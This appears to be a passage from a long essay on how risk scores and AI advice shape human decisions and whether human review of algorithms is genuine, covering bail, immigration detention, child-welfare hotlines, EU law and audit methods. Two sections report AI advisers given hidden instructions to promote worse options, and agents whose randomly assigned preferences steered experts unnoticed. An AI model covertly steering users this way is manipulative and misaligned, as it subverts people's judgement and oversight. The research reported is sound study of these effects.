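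*The Human Factor*, a study of the same tool, argues that the circumstances in which ICE worked affected both how officers used the algorithm and how the agency edited it. The evidence as a whole suggests that ICE's leadership chose a policy of more detention and then made the tool recommend it. The tool would then have justified a choice the leadership had already made, but it probably also changed the outcome for officers and detainees, since releases fell by half. A study that looked only at officers would find that the tool strongly influenced them and could easily miss that it also justified the leadership's policy.

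It is uncertain how much of the fall came from the recommendation itself. The economist Alex Albright points out that ICE's risk predictions changed at the same time. Hausman thinks the recommendations may also have carried extra weight because ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. An agency outside the United States or a hospital could still learn from the case by keeping every version of its tool. Auditors could then run the old version on new cases to see whose recommendations have changed, and they should ask whether new evidence about risk prompted the change.

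### When a justification changes the decision

A score can change a decision even when it serves only as a justification. Judge Hall might have been unwilling to release some defendants without a score to defend his decision. In those cases, the score would have changed his order even if he learned nothing about the defendant from it.

Kentucky's 2011 bail reform offers a way to test this. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge with details of the case and could tell her whether the state's tool rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate rating, about 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. The method of calculating the ratings did not change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

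*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analyzed about 131,000 cases and found that the recommendation increased lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%. Judges could already hear the risk rating, so the recommendation should have had little effect if it influenced them only by telling them about risk.

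Part of that rise could have come from the ratings, since the law also required judges to consider them. Albright therefore looked at defendants close to the cut-off. The tool gave each defendant up to 24 points, and 14 or more meant high risk. After the reform, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the reform, because judges reacted to the "high" label and felony convictions were more common above the cut-off. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

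Albright then estimated that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before they were required to. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect on lenient bail between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Just above the cut-off, 16% of defendants got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40% in marginal cases.

Another check is to look at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. A judge can see without the tool that they are low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is hard to explain if the recommendation worked only by providing information.

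Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the legislature's advice. This is an inference, because nobody measured blame or asked the judges about it. Some may have followed the recommendation because they thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, and others because it was slightly less trouble than giving a reason for departing from it. The data end in June 2013, so they don't show whether this effect faded with the rest of Kentucky's increase in lenient bail.

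Some other evidence suggests that blame matters. Esthappan cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges departed from scores to make harsher decisions after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That arrest is weak evidence about the person now in court, but it reminds the judge that she could be blamed for a mistake. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score".

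A recommendation may protect judges from blame more in some places than in others. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), reported that judges with more Black defendants responded less to Kentucky's recommendation, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and White defendants with identical scores. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover.

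#### A model of the cost of deviating

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how a recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Applied to bail, a judge can make two mistakes. She can detain someone who would have behaved well, at a cost of D, or release someone who commits a crime, at a cost of R. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, she should release anyone whose risk is no higher than:

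limit = D ÷ (D + R)

If a mistaken release is four times as bad as a mistaken detention, the judge's limit for releasing someone is a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty for making a mistake against the tool's recommendation. Suppose this penalty is 5 when she releases a man the tool recommended detaining and he commits a crime. Her limit for him falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If she puts his risk at 15%, having already used the recommendation as evidence, she will detain him, although she would release someone with the same risk whom the tool had not recommended detaining.

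Albright's explanation for Kentucky works in the other direction. A recommendation to release makes a mistaken release less costly to the judge:

| Recommendation | Cost to the judge of a mistaken detention | Cost to the judge of a mistaken release | Highest risk at which she releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Detain | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Release | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The model also allows for a penalty when a judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release. That penalty is probably small in bail cases, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem), so mistaken detentions stay hidden. Protection for judges who release defendants therefore explains what happened in Kentucky better than penalties for judges who detain them.

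McLaughlin and Spiess regard the extra penalty as a distortion, because it makes people follow recommendations when their private information should lead them to do otherwise. They propose giving fewer recommendations if people are afraid to ignore them, and none when the tool is unsure. But their basic model assumes the judge weighed the two mistakes correctly to begin with. If the public thinks a mistaken release is only twice as bad as a mistaken detention, and fear of the newspapers makes her treat it as four times as bad, her limit is 20% when it should be 33%. A recommendation that protects her from blame would then correct her decisions. Stevenson and Doleac's suggestion about lenient sentences for sex offenders in Virginia follows the same logic.

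Protecting people from blame when they follow a recommendation can improve their decisions or let them avoid responsibility, depending on whether the recommendation deserves to be followed. At ICE, this protection would have covered officers who detained people and left those who released people open to blame.

### How an institution can test for justification

A court can learn a good deal by having judges in the randomised trials described earlier record a provisional decision before the software shows or hides the score. Judges should not know which group a case is in until they have recorded that decision, because a judge who expects a score may already be counting on it to justify her decision. The record should also be confidential, because otherwise she may write down whatever is easiest to defend.

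Suppose that a court does this for 2,000 hearings. After recording her first view, the judge sees the score or not, listens to the lawyers and makes her order. The figures are invented, with equal groups to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First view matched the recommendation | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, final order also matched it | 695 | 690 |
| First view differed from the recommendation | 300 | 300 |
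| Of these, final order matched it | 40 | 15 |
| All final orders that matched it | 735 | 705 |

The judge switched to the recommended order in 40 cases when she had the score. Without the score she switched in 15, presumably because of something the lawyers told her, so the score caused only about 25 of the 40 switches. It also seems to have kept her from abandoning the recommended order in 5 cases. The score therefore changed a net 30 orders in 1,000, although 73.5% of her orders matched its recommendation.

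The court should next count how often she cited the score. Suppose she cited it in 441 of the 735 rulings that matched the recommendation (60%) and in 27 of the 265 that did not (10%). This would suggest that she mentions scores mainly when they support her ruling. The gap alone would not prove bad faith, because people naturally give the reasons for their decisions before the reasons against them.

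The two results are more informative together. If the score never led her to decide against its recommendation, it caused 30 of the 735 matching orders. Even if she cited it in all 30, the other 411 citations (93%) were in orders she would have made anyway. All 411 count as justificatory use under the definition at the start, but some may be honest agreement.

To tell whether she honestly agrees with the score or only uses it to justify her decisions, the court has to look at the 300 cases in which the score contradicted her first view. The score led her to change about 25 of those orders, or 8%. That low rate could reflect stubbornness, or it could be reasonable if she is usually right when she and the score disagree. Her stated objections help to distinguish the two. A reviewer can check how often each objection, such as "this score relies on old convictions", applied equally to scores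 that she accepted, and whether it concerns something the tool really leaves out.

Recording the first view makes the trial much more precise. A simple comparison of 73.5% with 70.5% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could easily miss an effect of 3 points. Comparing only cases with the same first view, and then combining the results, reduces the margin to about 1.6 points, because her first view accounts for most of the variation between cases.

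Writing down a view may also make a judge reluctant to abandon it. The trial would then understate the score's influence in ordinary hearings, where judges don't write down a view first. To check this, the court can skip the written view in a random share of hearings, still show the score in half of those, and compare the score's influence with and without a written view.

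## Testing whether the human review is real

A judge can use a score to defend a decision she has already made. She can also sign the tool's recommendation without reading the file, which makes the tool's decision look like a human one. The court's records would look the same if she had read every page.

### Why people approve without checking

Automation bias makes people follow bad advice and miss problems that the tool has not flagged. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed both effects in students performing a simulated flight task with reliable instruments. Some students also had an automated aid that occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the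 instruments contradicted it. In medicine, the review *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled several experiments and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Lack of time is an obvious cause. If an official has 80 files to approve in an eight-hour day and checking each recommendation against its file takes 15 minutes, she can check at most 32 and has to approve the other 48 unread. Newer tools can make this worse because they produce so much to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, so asking more often may not help.

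Sometimes the reviewer lacks the evidence needed to disagree. A recruiter who receives a ranking of 300 applicants and opens only the top 20 files cannot discover that the software misread the CV of the applicant ranked 140th. Experience may help people notice such gaps. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals in which those who delegated more to an AI agent produced more invalid work, and experts scrutinised the agent's output more often.

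Rules can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a recommendation. Many institutions ask for reasons when staff override one but not when they accept it. If a hearing takes five minutes and writing the reasons takes ten, overriding triples the time spent on the case. Written reasons also give a supervisor something to criticise, which staff can avoid by accepting the recommendation.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

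Officials may override a tool rarely because it is nearly always right or because they do not check it. Suppose that two offices each handle 10,000 cases a year and override 200 recommendations:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 180 | 180 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
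| Share of errors caught | 90% | 18% |
| Errors that go through | 20 | 820 |

Override rates alone don't show whether staff catch the algorithm's errors. Offices A and B have the same rate, even though staff in A are doing their job well and staff in B are missing most of the errors. A higher rate wouldn't prove that the review is working either, because staff may be overriding good advice.

Poland's job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014 to 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A clerk interviewed the person, entered the answers, and could change the resulting profile. Jędrzej Niklas reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019), written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that clerks questioned fewer than 1 profile in 100. He attributed this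 to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective, so accurate profiles are unlikely to explain the low rate. But clerks may have had more influence than the rate suggests, because they could have changed an answer during the interview to get a different profile, and the system would not have counted that as an override.

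Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. The risk level affects how much protection she gets. According to the Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers could raise the level but not lower it, and they kept the tool's level in 95% of cases. The other 5% were therefore all increases, so these figures don't show how often officers thought the level was too high. Eticas had no access to the ministry's internal data and relied largely on public documents and interviews.

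The New York Times (2024) reported that a judicial review examined the killings of 98 women in the system and found that 55 had a negligible or low risk level. This does not show that officers approved the levels without checking them. Most women in the system have low levels and killings are rare, so even a fairly accurate tool would give low levels to many of the women later killed. To judge the officers' review, we would need to know how often the file contained a clear reason to raise the level and how often officers raised it in those cases.

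### Planting known errors

An institution can test whether staff really review an algorithm's predictions by placing cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many of the errors staff catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

In a bail court, the planted case could be an old file with the names changed. The score would wrongly count a missed hearing, even though the court withdrew the warrant for it the same day. A judge can see the mistake by comparing the printout with the court record. This is a better test than a recommendation the researchers merely disagree with, because a judge who accepts that recommendation may have good reasons.

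Suppose that office B adds 100 cases in which the recommendation is wrong, and 100 similar cases in which it is right, to its 10,000. Staff override 18% of the wrong recommendations (95% confidence interval about 12% to 27%) and none of the right ones. They can evidently recognise some errors, but they miss most of them. If they had also overridden 16 of the right recommendations, they would hardly be distinguishing good advice from bad. Staff in office A would catch about 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations (83% to 94%).

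The test also gives a rough estimate of how often the tool is wrong. A second team re-examines the 200 real overrides and finds that 180 corrected an error. If staff catch 18% of errors, then:

errors in the year = 180 ÷ 0.18 = 1,000

Given the margin of error in the catch rate, the true number could be from about 670 to 1,500. This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the tool's own. If they are too obvious, the office will overestimate its catch rate and underestimate the number of errors that go through, so it should model the planted errors on mistakes that audits or appeals have uncovered.

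A few precautions make the result more reliable:

- Planted errors should be rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A test full of errors would make staff look more alert than they are.
- Staff should know that the office runs such tests but not which cases belong to them. The software has to stop planted cases before anyone acts on them.
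- The office should use the results to judge the arrangement rather than individuals. If 20 people share 100 planted errors, each sees five, which is too few to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.
- Some reviewers should get extra time for their planted cases. If they then catch most of the errors, the caseload is probably the problem. If they still miss them, they may lack the evidence or the knowledge to do better.

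At 15 minutes a case, the 200 test files would take 50 hours of staff time. That is a small burden compared with 820 uncaught errors, and the test can also settle disputes about how long a review should take. Inc. Russia describes one of 58 companies in a set of interviews by Anthropic's economists, where managers had hoped to avoid 90% of their planned hiring of claims processors. Staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking some claims when two minutes was supposed to be enough. The article treats this as resistance by people afraid for their jobs. It may have been, but the extra time may also have caught mistakes, and a test with planted errors would show whether it did.

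Asking users whether the advice was good is not a reliable test of their review. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional choices. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of the people they advised called them helpful.

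### Fifty analysts and an AI agent

Planted errors require cases with a right answer. Where reasonable people could decide either way, researchers can randomise which option the tool favours, as Lee and colleagues in effect did with admissions scores. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method to study professionals working with an AI agent, a program that does much of the work itself and discusses it with the user. Anthropic published its own summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, on 27 October 2026.

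The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it. They had to make four analytical decisions: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, how to compare farms, which farms to cover, and how to weight them (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants did not know about the coin flip.

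Analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about 50% of the time, because the coin was equally likely to land on either option. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. On balance, the choice followed the coin in about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those choices matched the agent's by luck, bringing the total to 86.

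Some analysts had taken a side before the agent argued for one. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. So the 86% did not come only from people accepting suggestions on questions where they had no view.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it did not. The main estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this was a one-sided test, so the usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.14, which is weak evidence.

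But the earlier decisions had already shaped the numbers. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* explains that by then the analysts had a threshold to apply, a 3–4% improvement in productivity, and could compare their own estimate with it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could weigh the final decision carefully and still reach a conclusion that the random assignments had largely determined, and an institution that tested only the last approval would miss that influence.

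The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed it either. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been honestly persuaded, but a supervisor reading their explanations would not have known where the arguments came from.

The study covered a single invented task, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so an institution may see less deference in ordinary use. TecnoAndroid also rightly objects that analysts can follow a sound argument for a defensible method without giving up their judgement. Neither option was wrong, so the study does not show how often these analysts would have accepted an error. Wright's (2026) headline, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*,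 goes further than the evidence. The study also does not show that analysts do worse with an agent. Another 11 chose to work without one, and 6 of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used one. But the 11 were less experienced on average, so this comparison is weak evidence about the agent's effect.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and all three researchers work there or belong to its fellowship programme. They registered their main hypotheses in advance. A company that sells an agent also has no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily customers defer to the agent. But Anthropic has publicly said that human oversight is important, and it designed both the task and the agents' instructions. Researchers elsewhere should repeat the trial with other tasks and other companies' agents.

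By contrast, the decisions of Lee and colleagues' admissions officers hardly changed with the score they saw. The two studies differ in almost every respect, including how strongly the tool favoured one option, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of replacing a score with an agent. It does suggest that an institution making that change should not rely on old evidence that its staff think for themselves.

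### What the law requires

In European law, whether a human has really reviewed a decision is a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

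This left a gap when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. A bank could claim that its employee had decided, and the scoring company could claim that it had only supplied a number. The EU Court of Justice closed much of the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

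The court did not specify how strongly a bank must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. A high refusal rate does not prove that a bank relies on the score, because a bank that refuses 95% of low scorers might have refused most of them anyway because of their debts. Hiding the score in a random share of applications would show how much the bank draws on it, and planting errors would show whether employees check it. The court did not require either test, but both would give a bank better evidence that its review is genuine than a signature does.

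Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

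These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Staff in office B could have training about automation bias, a button to override the tool and full authority to use it, and still miss 82% of the tool's errors.

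### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, whose experiment with Chen showed that scores can change people's attitude to risk, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can notice and correct a tool's mistakes. Most of the research suggests that people do this badly. A rule requiring review then offers little protection, but it makes a flawed tool easier to adopt because the agency can answer objections by pointing to the human reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker with six minutes per file instead of the officials who bought the tool.

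Others have since made similar arguments. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an economic reason for the problem. Producing another automated output costs almost nothing, but holding someone responsible for it requires attention to the particular case, so organisations use human review to keep up the appearance of responsibility. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on AI in government, and questions whether it keeps agencies accountable.

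Green's argument is strongest against review whose only purpose is to catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price note in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in these systems can have other roles, such as giving reasons, treating the person concerned with dignity and taking responsibility. In an appeal, for example, someone who catches only 18% of errors from files alone may do much better when the applicant brings a letter proving that the debt belongs to another man. Appeals also let reviewers spend more time on each case and less overall. An hour on each of 300 appeals takes 300 hours, while six minutes on each of 10,000 files takes 1,000. But many people with a good case never appeal, often because nobody told them that a tool was involved. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that debates about oversight focus on the official and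 neglect whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for human review. Naming a responsible official gives the public someone to question, but it is unfair to blame her for errors she had no time or evidence to find. The official who set her caseload should answer for those errors.

Review may also be worthwhile for catching rare, extreme errors. A caseworker who overlooks most small mistakes will probably still notice that the tool has recorded a newborn as having three convictions, or that every applicant this morning got the same score. If one such failure could cut off thousands of people's benefits, catching it may justify a year of otherwise unproductive review. An office can test whether reviewers catch these errors by planting a few and counting the results separately from those for smaller mistakes, though it may find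 that an automatic check for impossible values catches them more cheaply.

Green wants agencies to justify a tool in public before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. He does not propose removing people from decisions. Office B could not meet that standard of evidence with its 2% override rate. With a catch rate of 18%, it would have to give its staff fewer cases, get a better tool, or admit that the decisions are automated and give people the rights that follow.

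## How expertise and experience affect the use of advice

Staff in office B missed 82% of their tool's errors. Whether putting more experienced people in the job would help depends on what they have learned from their experience.

People use the word "expertise" for at least four things. A radiologist may be skilled at the task, able to read X-rays accurately without help. She may have many years in the job. She may be familiar with the tool and know which images it tends to misread. And she may know when she is likely to be wrong.

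Expertise and experience often, but not always, go together. A bail judge can spend 25 years in court without getting better at prediction, because she never finds out how the people she detained would have behaved. Familiarity with a tool can make someone quicker to notice its mistakes or more inclined to trust it. Experienced people can also be quite wrong about their own judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to students and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices swayed both groups equally. Unlike the students, the agents largely denied this and said they had gone by the property and the neighbourhood.

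### When an override raises accuracy

In a yes-or-no decision, an override corrects an error if the tool was wrong and creates one if the tool was right. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

If an official overrides the tool in 10% of cases, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points when she is right in 60% of those cases and falls by 2 points when she is right in 40%. Office B's staff were right in 90% of their overrides (180 of 200), which raised accuracy from 90% to 91.6% even though they missed most of the tool's errors.

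Overriding a tool improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is harder to achieve with a good tool because most of its recommendations are correct. If the tool is right in 90% of cases, someone who overrides at random will be right one time in ten. To break even, she has to override wrong recommendations at nine times the rate at which she overrides right ones. She needs a little over twice the rate with a tool that is right in 70% of cases, and 19 times the rate with one that is right in 95%.

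Being skilled at a task does not guarantee knowing when to override a tool. Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and two equally skilled officials would each be right in 700 without it. If their errors are unrelated to the tool's, each official disagrees with the tool in 380 cases and is right in 140 of them. One official always follows her own judgment, so accuracy falls to 70%. The other knows she is reliable about a particular kind of case and overrides the tool only in those cases, which make up 100 of the 380. If she is right in 70 of them, accuracy rises to 84%.

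The halfway mark applies only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For the judge in the earlier example, who detains anyone whose risk is above 20%, overrides to detain need to be right more than 20% of the time, and overrides to release more than 80%. The rule also changes when there are more than two options. An override can then replace one wrong answer with another, so the person has to be right more often than the tool in the cases where she overrides it.

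### Bail judges who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool was a points system much like the Public Safety Assessment, with scores from 1 to 6, and it recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

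A judge may override a tool because she is more lenient than the people who set its cut-off, so her overrides alone don't show how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

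Some of that 80% were people whom judges had detained. To get around the selective labels problem, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges largely by chance within a given shift. The judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who released 85% had a misconduct rate of 13%, and judges who released 95% had a rate of 14%. Extending that trend to 100% gives 14.5%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone in the group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

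By this method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 69% figure is one of the study's least certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

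The extended line is another source of doubt. It implies a misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who actually got out. By a rough calculation, those who stayed in jail would then have had a rate of about 9%, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. But the line's margin of error allows any rate from zero to about 20%.

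The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. The estimated share has a standard error of 6 points. Angelova and colleagues also ran a more cautious analysis, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowing for the best and worst cases beyond that, and the share was still at least 87%. If judges had not been assigned by chance, best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants would allow any share from 0% to 98%.

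#### What the better judges had in common

The differences between judges were fairly stable. A judge's record in the first half of her cases predicted her record in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience did not predict which judges did better, and neither did gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor or the judge's override rate. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could easily be chance, because the interval runs from about 1 point to 48 and Angelova and colleagues tested eight characteristics.

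The "high-skill" group in these comparisons was also larger than the 10% in the headline finding. Individual records were too noisy to identify which judges beat the algorithm, so the group included every judge whose probability of underperforming the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges probably also did worse than the algorithm, but by a smaller margin than the other group.

The better and weaker judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used private information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that pretrial staff had noted, such as a threat to a witness. They set money bail more often, which sorts defendants partly by what they can afford. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people after the violent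 arrest of an unrelated defendant, the reaction to bad news described earlier. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

Skill in this court therefore seems to have consisted largely of knowing which of the extra facts were useful. The single judge in the Dane County trial, who ordered fewer needless cash bonds than the PSA's recommendations would have led to, may have been one of the more skilled judges.

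Angelova and colleagues cite studies in other fields, which mostly find that people override advice too often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors' departures from a guideline on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, mostly weren't based on measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

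### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally created conditions close to those of an experiment with planted errors. Hotline workers there decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. Until February 2019, a fault made the software read some facts about families as zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The workers did not know about the fault, but they heard the calls and could look up the correct records.

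De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. The tool evidently influenced decisions, since the share of families investigated rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% after among those whose correct score would have triggered a "mandatory" investigation, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

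The workers did not follow wrong scores blindly, though. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% if the correct score was higher than the displayed one and around 30% if it was not. The extra investigations seem to have been warranted, since the agency went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families with the same displayed scores.

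Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with the mandatory flag, and they investigated 66% of all such reports. They still investigated 57% of the reports that were flagged only because of the error.

This is the best-known evidence against the view, which Green defends, that people rarely correct a tool's mistakes, but it doesn't show that the workers noticed any mistakes. A worker who finds six earlier reports in a family's file will probably want to investigate regardless of the score. The fault could hide a history only if the family had one, so the families it underrated had more alarming files than other families with the same displayed score. Workers might have investigated them just as often with no score at all. A better comparison is between families whose correct scores were all in the mandatory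 range. Workers investigated about the same share of these families however low the displayed score was, so the errors seem to have misled the workers very little.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience helped, because these workers had learned to screen calls before they had a score. They wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) examined this question in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who had started afterwards and 49 temporary staff.

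The junior workers' decisions followed the score more closely than the senior workers' did. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the scale raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points if the worker was senior and 1.1 if she was junior. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for junior ones. But the temporary staff followed the score no more closely than the senior workers did, so inexperience alone can't explain the difference. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to start relying on it.

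Experience made no detectable difference to how workers coped with the fault:

| Workers | Change in investigations when the score was too low | Change when the score was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | +14 points | −2 points |
| Junior | +15 points | +2 points |
| Temporary | +14 points | −1 point |

These figures compare wrong scores with correct ones in cases without the mandatory flag, after adjusting for other features of the report. All three groups compensated for scores that were too low, but none clearly corrected scores that were too high. A difference of a few points between the groups could have gone undetected. Still, people who had never done the job without a score compensated about as well as those who had, presumably because they heard the same calls and could see the same records.

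Cheng and Chouldechova measured how closely decisions matched the score, not how good the decisions were. They had no reliable record of which children were maltreated. If the tool predicts better than a junior worker does, she may be wise to follow it more closely than her senior colleagues do. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, which could account for some of the differences between the groups.

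### Radiologists at different levels of experience

Medical images are a better test of accuracy, because researchers can often establish the correct answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

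| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
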